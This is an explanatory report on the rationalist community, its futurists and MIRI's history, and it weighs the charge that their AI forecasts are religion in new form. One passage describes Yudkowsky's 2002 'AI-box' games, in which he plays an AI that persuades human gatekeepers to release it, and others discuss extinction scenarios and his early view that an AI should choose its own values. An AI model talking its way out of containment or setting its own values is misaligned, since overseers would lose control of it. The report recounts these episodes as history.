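# The rationalist community, its futurist thinkers, and the charge that its beliefs are old religion in new form

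## The people, the groups and the words

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who came together in the late 2000s around a few blogs, above all Less Wrong (also spelled LessWrong), which the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its members try to reason better than people usually do, by studying common errors of judgement and putting probabilities on their beliefs. Many also expect machines to outthink people before long, and fear that such machines will kill everyone. These ideas have spread to the companies that build AI and to government. In the autumn of 2026, politicians in the United States began to dispute them openly, often under the name of a larger neighbouring movement, effective altruism.

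The dispute is partly about technology and partly about whether people who expect a machine to end or perfect the world reached that forecast by reasoning or adopted an old religious story in new words.

### Three futurists

Eliezer Yudkowsky was born in Chicago in 1979 and grew up in a Modern Orthodox Jewish family, though he is now secular. He left middle school because of ill health, never attended high school or university, and taught himself. In 2000 he co-founded the institute that became MIRI, and between 2006 and 2009 he wrote the Sequences, the several hundred essays that are still Less Wrong's core text. Many of the site's readers found it through his long Harry Potter fan fiction, whose hero applies the methods of science to magic. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which "it" is a machine far more intelligent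 than people.

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher with a background in physics, logic and neuroscience. He held a chair at Oxford from 2008 to 2024, according to his curriculum vitae, and directed the Future of Humanity Institute there from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the worry about AI to a wide public. On his website, Bostrom credits the institute with helping to "incubate" both the rationalist community and effective altruism. He also complains that people who have read only some of his papers take him for a "gung-ho transhumanist", and says his views are more tentative.

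Ray Kurzweil, born in New York in 1948, made his name as an inventor. He led the development of a machine that reads printed text aloud to blind people, which he presented in 1976, and later built electronic keyboards that imitate acoustic instruments. He has worked at Google since 2012. As a futurist he is known for predicting that the singularity will arrive in 2045. Writers use "the singularity" for several different predictions, all about a point when technology changes life beyond recognition. Kurzweil looks forward to his version, which TIME described in 2024 as a moment when people merge with AI through links between brain and computer. According to *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Next Big Idea Club's summary of his latest book, this will expand human intelligence "a millionfold".

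### MIRI, Less Wrong and effective altruism

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and by MIRI's own account its founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within three years Yudkowsky had decided that this plan had a problem, because nobody knew how to make such a machine share human values. Researchers now call this the alignment problem. MIRI worked on it for most of two decades, largely through mathematics, and by 2020 its leaders had lost confidence that they or anyone else would solve it in time. The institute now addresses governments and the public. Its staff hold that "the default outcome is human extinction" and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone solves the alignment problem.

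LessWrong is a public forum where anyone can register, post essays and argue in the comments. On the welcome page, its team gives the site's purpose as "improving human reasoning and decision-making", and the essays cover many subjects, including history, biology, economics and relationships. The team says AI has a special place on the site because an AI researcher's writings seeded it, many early members decided long ago that AI would matter enormously, and the people who run it today do so mainly because they want powerful AI to turn out well. The site was therefore concerned with AI from the start, rather than coming to it later through a neutral interest in clear thinking.

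Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with money and work. It grew out of a 1972 argument by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, summarized in an explainer by the news agency AFP in The Standard (October 2026). Singer argued that if you ought to ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in front of you, you ought to make larger sacrifices for children abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 two finance workers founded GiveWell to measure how much good charities do. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members give at least a tenth of their income. The movement's main causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophes, including those that AI might cause. Its membership overlaps heavily with the rationalist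 community's, but the two are distinct, since a person can give to malaria charities for life without having an opinion about superintelligent machines.

### A borrowed name

Rationalism has a different meaning in the history of philosophy, where it is the view that reason can discover important truths about the world without help from the senses. René Descartes, Baruch Spinoza and Gottfried Leibniz held this view in the seventeenth century. Their opponents, the empiricists, answered that knowledge of the world comes from experience.

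The people of Less Wrong are closer to the empiricists. They prize Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability that determines how far new evidence should shift a belief. The rule can't be applied without evidence. They also have less faith in human reason than Descartes did. Kleske (2026), in *Rationalists*, a critical primer on the movement, writes that Enlightenment thinkers relied on reason as a faculty, whereas this community treats it as "broken firmware in need of patching". Members try to correct its faults with psychology, in particular Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on systematic errors of judgement. When members call someone "rational", they mean that the person's habits of thought tend to produce accurate beliefs and decisions that serve the person's goals.

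### Words for the future and words for the end

Four terms come from the futurists and their allies.

*Transhumanism* is the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and other limits of the human body and mind. Kurzweil has acted on this view by signing up with Alcor, which will store his body in liquid nitrogen if he dies, in the hope that later medicine can revive him.

A *superintelligence* is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, including ones as different as physics and negotiation. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it outperforms people only at chess.

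An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. Bostrom's short version is "ways in which we could screw up badly and permanently". The Black Death killed a third or more of the people of Europe, but it does not count because Europe recovered. An engineered virus that killed everybody would count, and so would a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it killed no one.

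*Longtermism* is the view that protecting the interests of generations far into the future is a key moral priority. Suppose a donor can either buy bed nets to save children from malaria this year or fund research that slightly lowers the chance of a plague ending humanity within a century. A longtermist may well choose the research, since trillions of people could live in the future if humanity survives. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a leader from The Economist in Hindustan Times (October 2026), objects that such reasoning can deprive good causes of money today, and that nobody can really do calculations on that scale.

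The other three terms belong to the study of religion, and critics of the futurists have borrowed them.

An *eschatology* is a doctrine about the end of the present world, judgement and what follows. One example is the Christian teaching that God will raise and judge the dead. A believer can hold this doctrine without expecting these events to happen soon.

*Apocalypticism* is the belief that the present world will soon end and that a transformed one will replace it. In 1831 William Miller, a farmer in New York State, began to preach that Christ would return in about 1843. He had worked out the date from the Book of Daniel more than a decade earlier. His followers eventually settled on 22 October 1844, and some left their crops unharvested in the fields.

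*Millenarianism* is a movement's belief that life on earth will soon be totally transformed for its members as a group. In 1534 radical Anabaptists, a Protestant group, took over the German town of Münster, proclaimed it the New Jerusalem, held goods in common and waited for the rest of the world to perish. They expected the new order to come in their own town, for all the faithful together, rather than in heaven after death.

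*Apocalyptic* and *millenarian* are worth distinguishing because a person can forecast the end of the world without promising a better one afterwards. Writers often treat the words as synonyms, though, and one movement can be both.

### A short timeline

The dates for MIRI below follow its own history and the more detailed Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

- **1988:** Max More and Tom Bell start the magazine *Extropy*. The Extropians, a libertarian and optimistic group of transhumanists, form around it and later around a mailing list.
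- **July 2000:** Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.
- **2005:** Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opens at Oxford, and Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*.
- **2007:** Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launch GiveWell.
- **2009:** Yudkowsky starts Less Wrong, in February by most accounts and in early March according to the EA Forum.
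- **January 2013:** The Singularity Institute changes its name to MIRI.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **2022:** The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a leading funder of effective altruism, and in 2024 a court sentences him to 25 years in prison for fraud.
- **September 2025:** Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
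- **September 2026:** Jacob Coxon, a researcher with ties to both movements, quits the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that draws more than 100 million views. Trump administration officials attack effective altruism by name.
- **December 2026:** MIRI, which set out to hasten smarter-than-human AI, is campaigning for a halt.

### What the dispute is about

Members of the community say that they follow arguments and evidence about a technology. The LessWrong team asks contributors to care about "what's actually true (not just what's convenient or pleasant to believe)". On this account, the forecast of extinction is a conclusion drawn from premises that anyone may dispute. MIRI's two main premises are that leading companies are on course to build machines smarter than people, and that they will do so before anyone knows how to align them. Someone could answer this argument without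 mentioning religion by showing that alignment is easy or that progress is about to stall.

Critics reply that the belief does not rest on the argument, and some see it as an old story of doom and salvation. Kleske finds "apocalyptic prophecy" and "messianic conviction" mixed in with the probability theory. In *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, Johnson (2026) describes rationalists, both the optimists and those who expect ruin, as an eschatological movement awaiting the "millenarian arrival of a Machine God".

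Other critics see an old ideology. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the effort to bring about a good singularity), cosmism (a vision of humanity spreading through space and remaking it), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They treat the seven as one bundle with roots in eugenics, the project of improving the human stock by controlling who has children. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, in The New Republic, argues from the left that effective altruism comes close to giving the very rich moral permission to pile up wealth and power.

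These charges often arrive together, and they are easier to judge apart. Four separate questions are in play, concerning form, descent, truth and conduct.

A forecast resembles religion in form if it has the same parts as a religious story about the end: a world about to pass away, a few people who know, a power beyond human control, and a choice between ruin and paradise. Comparing the two may show only a partial match. A forecast of extinction with no survivors has no new world after the end, for example, and Kurzweil expects humans to merge with machines without a catastrophe first.

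Descent is the historical question of whether these people took their ideas from earlier believers or ideologues, directly or through intermediaries. The evidence has to be books read, teachers, letters and shared memberships. Likeness alone does not establish descent, since two peoples who live beside rivers may both tell flood stories without ever having met. Ideas can also lose their likeness to their sources, as with modern chemistry, which grew partly out of alchemy and looks very little like it.

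Whether the community's beliefs about AI are true depends on whether AI will surpass people in nearly everything, how soon, and whether anyone can control it. To judge them, one can look at how actual systems perform, how past forecasts turned out and how good the arguments are. The Economist's leader writer in the Hindustan Times thinks some effective altruists reach repugnant moral conclusions but calls their repeated success in predicting rapid AI progress impressive. That success counts in their favour, though they could be right about the speed of progress and wrong about extinction. A harsher critic, the columnist in Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* (September 2026), dismisses the popular versions of these philosophies as absurd but warns readers not to infer that AI is safe.

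Conduct means how the groups treat members, money, dissent and outsiders. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, makes a charge about conduct by calling effective altruism "a dangerous cult". The Economist's writer thinks such language too crude. Whoever is right, bad behaviour and false belief can occur without each other. The rulers of Münster executed their opponents, while Miller's followers were mostly peaceable churchgoers, and both groups were wrong about the end of the world. Likewise, Bankman-Fried's fraud is evidence about him, and perhaps about the judgement of those who took his money, but not about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

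## From the Extropian mailing list to Less Wrong, 1988 to 2013

The people who later built the rationalist community met on mailing lists whose archives are still online, so much of the evidence about where their ideas came from survives. The first of these lists belonged to the Extropians, a group of mostly American optimists who had little patience with talk of doom.

### The Extropians

In 1988 Max O'Connor, a British philosophy student, left Oxford for a doctorate in Los Angeles. With a fellow student, Tom Bell, he started *Extropy*, a magazine about longer lives, smarter minds, space and free markets. The name is the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. O'Connor renamed himself Max More, explaining that his goal was "always to improve, never to be static" (quoted in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* by the sociologist James Hughes, 2002). The magazine had published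 17 issues by 1996, according to Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of its contents. Contributors included the roboticist Hans Moravec and the programmers Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, both of whom later became known for early work on digital money.

Max More set out the group's beliefs in a manifesto that he kept revising. The version he posted to the mailing list in July 1996, *The Extropian Principles*, has five headings. "Boundless expansion" means wanting more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and an end to every political or biological limit. "Self-transformation" covers the means, from critical thinking to drugs and, eventually, computers joined to the brain. "Dynamic optimism" is a duty to expect good results and work for them. "Intelligent technology" means using technology to achieve these goals. "Spontaneous order" means trusting markets and distrusting the state.

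More wrote that religions had given people meaning but had "suppressed intelligence and stifled progress". He distinguished his optimism from faith, which he defined as confidence that some outside force, "whether God, State, or extraterrestrials", will solve our problems. He also accused "apocalyptic environmentalism" of hallucinating catastrophe. He mentioned the Singularity once, as something that "some of us" expect. The ten books he recommended first include Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (on nanotechnology, the building of machines from single atoms), Moravec's *Mind Children* and Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. None of the ten is a work of theology. A religious idea could still have reached the Extropians through the novelists and engineers they admired, but someone would have to trace the idea through those writers to show it.

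The mailing list eventually mattered more than the magazine. In August 1996, More and Finney agreed from memory that the list had started in August 1991. Hughes dates the group's formal body, the Extropy Institute, to 1992, while Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* gives 1990. At the institute's first conference, in 1994, Moravec spoke on how robots would inevitably replace people. A reporter for The Observer (1995) found programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and libertarians at a gathering in a Culver City apartment, but most subscribers never met another Extropian in person.

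Hughes reports a poll of the list from early 2002 in which more than 80% of respondents were male, more than half were under 30, and about 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists. Their average date for the next breakthrough that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" was 2017, though about a fifth expected no such event. Hughes, who wanted transhumanism to move to the left, complained that subscribers usually dismissed the dangers of new technology as fixable or worth the risk. He also called the Singularity "techno-Rapture", so the comparison with religion was already circulating among transhumanists by 2002.

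Three people on the list were important to what came later. Robin Hanson, an economist, later started the blog on which Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences. Bostrom found the Extropians' politics too narrow and organized a rival body, the World Transhumanist Association, with room for academics and non-libertarians. (Hughes dates it to 1997, while the Lifeboat Foundation dates it to 1998.) More was also softening his position. In September 1998 he asked the list to comment on a draft, *Extropian Principles 3.0*, which had seven principles instead of five, and the finished version replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society". Yudkowsky had joined the list as a teenager.

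### "As fast as possible"

Yudkowsky took the idea of the Singularity from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), a post to the list, he described borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from the library and reaching a sentence on page 47 about the point where human history "will have reached a kind of singularity". His first thought was "Yes, he's right", and his second was that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), an autobiographical essay reprinted on the website Read the Sequences, he denied that the idea had come as a thunderbolt and called it "just massively obvious in retrospect". In both versions, he chose his life's work on the spot.

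In November 1996, when he was seventeen, Yudkowsky announced two new web pages in *Sites* (1996), a post addressed to "all humans on the planet Earth". One page, *Staring into the Singularity*, offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

He was confident because he assumed that a mind far more intelligent than ours would also be far more moral. *My Childhood Death Spiral* traces this assumption to his upbringing. When he questioned Judaism as a boy, his parents told him that logic has limits and that he would understand with more experience. He concluded that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. His own ethics had come from careful thought, so he reasoned that more thought would produce more ethics, and that superintelligence must bring "supermorality".

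By 1997 he had an argument that building such a mind was right even if nobody knew what "right" meant. He reconstructed it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, another of the 2008 essays. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same, so building a superintelligence gains nothing and loses nothing. The expected gain from building one is then

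*p* × (the gain if life has a meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0.

The second term is zero whatever *p* is, so one may reason as though life has a meaning. People have looked for that meaning for 2,500 years without agreeing on it, so the sensible course is to build something intelligent enough to find it. Anyone who objects that the machine would wipe out humanity must think either that doing so is right, or that nothing is right, in which case there is no reason not to build it.

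The algebra is correct, but it doesn't determine whether the gain in the first term is positive. Yudkowsky got a positive number by assuming that any mind that worked out what was right would necessarily do it. He later identified this assumption as the hidden step.

Yudkowsky's posts of 1998 did not promise that people would survive. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* concedes that the "Powers", his word for superintelligent beings, might be ethical and still take humanity apart for its atoms. He was ready to accept this, and asked "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater", since some generation will have to face the choice sooner or later. He added that his commitment would hardly change whether the chance of such outcomes was 0% or 90%. The post ends with the greatest of all programmers looking out on "the Final Dawn".

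In an exchange on the list three months later, Bostrom challenged the unstated assumption. He was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral", since some very intelligent people are wicked. He allowed that a clever enough mind might recognize what is good, but thought it might not act on that knowledge. He therefore wanted to build strong moral drives into the machines, with a high value on human survival.

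Yudkowsky (1998) replied that this was "exactly the wrong answer". The programmers might choose the wrong values, or values that conflict. If they ordered the machine to preserve humans and defined "human" too rigidly, people might live for billions of years, "endlessly screaming", forbidden to change even enough to relieve their boredom. Small errors at the start would either cancel out or grow, and he saw no way to predict which. He thought it safer to have the AI look for correct answers by itself, and wrote that making sure it would be kind to people "would be immoral".

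Yudkowsky later came to think that he had been wrong about the main point and that Bostrom had been right. He still believed, as he had said in his reply, that a slightly wrong description of human values could produce a horror, but he no longer hoped that a machine left to itself would find the right values anyway. Without that hope, the same worry becomes an argument for stopping.

### Shock levels and a new list

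Yudkowsky thought that many arguments about the future failed because people were reacting to its strangeness. Around 1999 he proposed a scale of "future shock levels", named after Alvin Toffler's 1970 book *Future Shock*. A person's level is the highest one they can contemplate calmly. Level 0 is the technology already around them. Level 1 includes virtual reality and living to a hundred, and level 2 includes the end of ageing and travel between planets. Level 3 includes nanotechnology, human-level AI and copying a mind into a computer. Level 4 is the Singularity and the end of life as we know it. The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, a notice from a group that promotes nanotechnology, told readers that they had probably picked the right level for themselves if the lower ones seemed boring and the higher ones flaky. It recommended the scale as a tool for spreading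 ideas, since speakers could use it to choose words that suited their audience.

The scale measures comfort, which people can easily confuse with being right. A self-described former Singularitarian makes this point in *Shock levels are point estimates*, a later discussion on Less Wrong, where he says he can talk about any scenario, however wild, without believing that it will happen. He adds that the people who consider the higher levels more correct are those already on them.

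SL4, short for "shock level four", was a mailing list for people who already thought such ideas were worth discussing. Timelines dates its first message to 6 February 2000, whereas the history page on LessWrong puts its creation at "around 2001". Many subscribers came from the Extropians. The list's main subject was AI, and whether it would be safe if nobody took special care.

In 2002 Yudkowsky tested his critics' claim that people could keep a dangerous AI locked in a computer with no connection to the world. He played the AI in a conversation with a volunteer "gatekeeper", whose only task was to refuse to let it out. Timelines records that he persuaded Nathan Russell to let him out in March and David McFadzean in July. Two games against people from his own circle prove little about machines, but they do count against the idea that a sensible gatekeeper is enough to keep an AI contained.

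### An institute to build the thing

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and rewrites itself, each improved version designing the next, until it passes human ability. He wanted it by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He thought that nanotechnology was the most likely thing to wipe out the human race and that only a superintelligence could prevent this, so the AI had to come before nanotechnology.

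Under the plan, volunteers would write the core of the AI as free software, and companies would pay for its development because it would first be useful as an aid to programmers. A nonprofit, the "Singularity Institute", would begin with one or two full-time developers and seek money from Silicon Valley millionaires. Supporters were also to "be prepared to move against attempts to regulate the development of AI", or to evade the rules if they passed, and the project might have to move to Australia or China.

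Yudkowsky and his two co-founders set up the institute in July 2000. He soon decided that a small private team could build the seed AI without an industry behind it, which made much of the plan obsolete, but the aim stayed the same. When the institute won tax-exempt status in April 2001, he sent out an announcement stating that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" (Foresight Institute, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*).

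The same announcement mentions "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals make it benevolent, and the institute's stated mission from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders therefore did give some thought to safety at first, but as a part of the design, to be worked out while building at full speed.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

The change came in two steps. Some of Yudkowsky's readers remember it as complete by early 2001, but he puts the decisive moment in late 2002.

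In April 2001 Yudkowsky released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length treatment of how to give a self-improving machine benevolent goals, which he had told Bostrom it would be immoral to attempt. But he still meant to continue with his existing plan. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he describes his younger self fighting "a rearguard action against the truth", granting a little more probability to disaster each time and finding new justifications for the plan, without ever telling anyone outright that he had been wrong.

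He says a new understanding of intelligence ended the retreat. He had thought of it as a quality that naturally brought wisdom, but came to see it as a physical process that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. In his words on Read the Sequences, "smart was no longer a property, but an engine". Such a process can steer toward any outcome. If nothing in it selects for good outcomes, and good outcomes are a tiny share of all the possible ones, then a powerful mind that nobody has aimed with great care will almost certainly bring about a terrible one.

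He published his account of the result, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, on 30 September 2008. When he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they "really would have done", he wrote, "I knew I had to stop." Until then he had believed that the intelligence explosion could not go wrong. Nanotechnology might kill everybody first, but if humanity lasted long enough to build a superintelligence, it would be too clever to be corrupted. Now he accepted that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his intentions and however careful his arguments for taking the risk. He also admits that he had flinched from saying "I'm not ready to write code" because it lowered a person's status among AI researchers.

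This is one man's memory of his own conversion, written six years later to teach his readers a lesson. He warned them that memory is unreliable and that he found his old writings too painful to reread, but the archives support his account on the essentials. They contain the 1996 slogan, the quarrel with Bostrom and the plan with its deadline. They also show that his fear of AI came late. He did not get it from the Extropians, whose principles called for dismissing gloom, and he resisted it for years after Bostrom had put the main objection to him. A critic who thinks he inherited a complete apocalyptic belief has to explain why he started with only the hopeful half.

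He kept the goal, and "stop" meant only that he would not build until he knew how. In 2003 the institute cancelled Flare, the programming language it had been developing for its AI, but it kept looking for bright programmers. As late as 2013, its mission statement included the option of building a smarter-than-human intelligence with "humane, stable goals" if that proved necessary.

### The detour through rationality

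Yudkowsky now had a hard research problem and almost nobody to work on it with. According to LessWrong's history page, he was frustrated that people on his lists could not think in ways that seemed obviously rational to him. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, then published a long beginner's guide to it in 2003. In April of that year, he told readers of SL4 that he was planning a book on rationality to attract talented people to the institute.

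He then went quiet and worked on AI alone. When he made less progress than he had hoped, he turned back to teaching. According to the history page, he meant to build a culture that could find and train AI safety researchers, and then return to the research himself. So the rationality writing was a recruiting effort from early on. Newcomers who came for advice on clear thinking were reading an author who hoped it would lead them to AI safety, though that does not make the lessons wrong.

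The other reason came from his own past. In 1997 he was good at demolishing other people's arguments but had never applied that skill to his own. He had not yet heard of Daniel Kahneman, or of "motivated skepticism", the habit of demanding more proof for unwelcome ideas than for welcome ones. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* calls his later essays "the letter I wish I could have written to myself".

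The essays appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog that began in November 2006. Accounts of who founded it differ. Timelines names Yudkowsky in one place and Hanson in another, while LessWrong's history page calls it a group blog with the two men as its main contributors, which fits what they published there. Yudkowsky often wrote an essay a day, each building on those before it, and readers came to call them the Sequences. They cover probability, evolution, quantum physics, the meaning of words and the foundations of ethics. The warnings about AI come after many essays that prepare the reader for them.

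In November and December 2008, the two hosts argued about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky thought a single machine could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, a sudden leap they called "foom". Hanson expected progress to spread over many projects and a longer time. Neither persuaded the other, but the community's founding blog had published, at length, a well-informed opponent's case against the community's most famous forecast. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

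### Less Wrong and its readers

In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new site, Less Wrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog. Anyone could now write posts, and readers voted them up or down, as on Reddit. Yudkowsky finished the Sequences that April. The site was busiest from 2011 to 2013 and at its height drew more than 15,000 page views a day, a modest number given how widely its ideas spread.

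Three men from the Extropian list had supplied the blog, essays and sponsor behind Less Wrong. Its first readers came from Overcoming Bias and SL4, and others came from neighbouring lists. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, the founder of an older list on speculative philosophy told its members that he now spent most of his time online at Less Wrong, where he was writing about decision theory. He had noticed that people who liked his list's ideas tended to like the Singularity too. He also told them that Bostrom's institute at Oxford sponsored the new site and that Yudkowsky "effectively" owned it.

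Yudkowsky's fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, was the most surprising way into the community. He published it online in instalments from 28 February 2010 to March 2015, and it reached people who were unlikely to read an essay on probability. Timelines cites later surveys in which at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 named the story as one of their first points of contact with the institute. Their support mattered a good deal to a small charity, but four donors are too few to show how the story affected its thousands of ordinary readers.

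Less Wrong also brought people to the institute, as Yudkowsky had planned. The institute's Visiting Fellows programme, which began in 2009, brought in outsiders for several weeks of research, and many of them had first heard of the institute through the site. By 2010 the community was well known enough to appear in fiction. Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, published that June, has characters and projects modelled on Overcoming Bias, Less Wrong and Friendly AI.

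### New institutions and scattered writers

As the audience grew, the institute came under closer scrutiny. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell posted a long critique of the institute on Less Wrong. He doubted that its theories were grounded enough in evidence and that donors could tell whether their money achieved anything. Luke Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern in April 2011 and become executive director that November, had by then begun making the institute more professional.

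In 2012 Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which separated the institute's teaching from its research. CFAR began as an offshoot of the institute and worked under the name "Rationality Group" before its formal launch. It taught the ideas of the Sequences in person, at workshops where participants practised techniques for making decisions and changing habits. CFAR held about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020.

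In December 2012 the institute also sold its public conference, the Singularity Summit, along with its old name, to Singularity University, an unrelated training company. On 30 January 2013 it became MIRI and narrowed its work to mathematical research on how to make AI safe. By then most people associated "Singularity" with Kurzweil's optimistic forecasts, and the institute had long since stopped urging people to reach it as fast as possible.

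Around the same time, many of Less Wrong's best writers left the site. The history page gives several reasons. So many members had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area that they could talk in person, and the new organizations took up their time. Yudkowsky went back to AI research. Prominent authors also wanted to write in their own voice "without asking if it was within the bounds of Less Wrong".

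The most successful of them was Scott Alexander, who had posted there as Yvain and later became a psychiatrist. In February 2013 he started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, where he wrote long, funny essays on medicine, statistics and politics for readers who often had no interest in AI. Many people came to know the community mainly through the blog. Alexander took it down in 2020 because a New York Times reporter planned to print his full name. He has written its successor, Astral Codex Ten, since 2021.

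Less Wrong nearly died in 2016 and 2017, when activity reached its lowest point. The site's history page, written around then, mentions its "former glories". Some members saw the community losing its main gathering place. Others think the scattering did the community good, because people who could no longer rely on Yudkowsky had to organize local meetings and find their own leaders. In 2017 a small team led by Oliver Habryka rebuilt the site on new software, moved the old essays over and persuaded enough people to write for it again that it recovered.

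## How Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky differ about the future

Outsiders have often taken Yudkowsky for a follower of Kurzweil. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science writer John Horgan recalls making that assumption when he interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, and says the interview "didn't go well". Kurzweil expects people to become superintelligent by merging with machines, whereas Yudkowsky expects superintelligent machines to kill everyone unless somebody stops the companies trying to build them. Bostrom has spent much of his career arguing that the future could turn out well or badly. Because these views differ so much, anyone who compares belief in the Singularity with a religion has to say whose belief they mean.

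### Three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) tried to clear up the confusion in a short essay for his institute's blog. He distinguished three schools of thought about the Singularity, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technology helps build more technology, so change speeds up, and people who judge by their own lifetimes underestimate future change. Its stronger claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

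*Event horizon* is Vernor Vinge's school, named after the boundary of a black hole, past which no outside observer can see. Humans have been the cleverest minds on earth for about a hundred thousand years, and human brains have produced every invention. The core claim is that once technology produces something cleverer, the future will be stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can predict such a future at all, just as nobody could know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move without playing as well as Deep Blue.

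The term *intelligence explosion* comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and so on. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Yudkowsky puts himself in this school. Its strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence rises rapidly until it reaches physical limits, at the speed of transistors rather than brain cells.

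Yudkowsky complained of people who mash the three schools of thought about the Singularity into "Singularity paste". He thought the schools' core claims supported one another but their strong claims clashed. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099. Somewhere along that curve, machines become smarter than people. From that point the forecast contradicts Vinge, who thinks nobody can outguess such minds. It also contradicts Good's school, which expects machines doing research at electronic speed to push progress far above the old curve.

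He also listed a "dreaded fourth meaning", Apocalyptism, the rumour that some nerds expect an unspecified huge event and that the whole thing is "geek religion". He objected that people who repeat the rumour have missed all three theses, and he refused to call anything a school of thought unless it had premises and a conclusion. That is a reasonable test of whether there is an argument to answer, though people can also hold a well-argued belief for other reasons.

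### An illustration with invented numbers

A toy equation shows why the choice between steady acceleration and an explosion matters so much. Let *I* be the intelligence of a system that does research on itself, and let it grow according to

dI/dt = cI^k.

The left side is the speed of growth. The constant *c* sets the general pace, and the exponent *k* sets how strongly a gain in intelligence speeds up further gains. In this example, *c* is 0.1 a year and *I* starts at 1.

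| *k* | *I* after 5 years | *I* after 9 years | *I* after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 10.00 | no finite value |

With *k* = 0.5, a system has to become four times as intelligent to improve twice as fast, so it keeps growing but its percentage gains shrink. With *k* = 1, the percentage gain stays the same, as with compound interest. With *k* = 2, a system that is twice as intelligent improves four times as fast. Its first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

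The first column of results shows the three systems at 1.56, 1.65 and 2.00 after five years. Ordinary measurement error could easily lead someone to confuse the first two. Five years later, one has more than doubled and another has exceeded the chart's range. A smooth record so far therefore gives forecasters only weak evidence about which curve we are on.

Nothing physical becomes infinite, so something has to stop the equation's third curve before year ten. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines the same equation and treats the vertical line as a sign that the model must break down before then. He also points out that the model ignores how long each round of improvement takes, since a new AI system has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help with the next one. If each round always takes at least a month, say, growth can become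 extremely fast but never vertical, however large each improvement is.

Ord's third point is that the equation is only one of many possible ones. If the speed of growth is instead proportional to *I* times the logarithm of *I*, then *I* grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. The original equation also reduces intelligence to a single number, keeps *k* fixed forever, and leaves out rival companies, electricity and money, and it can't show whether the resulting machine would be kind.

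### Kurzweil's curve

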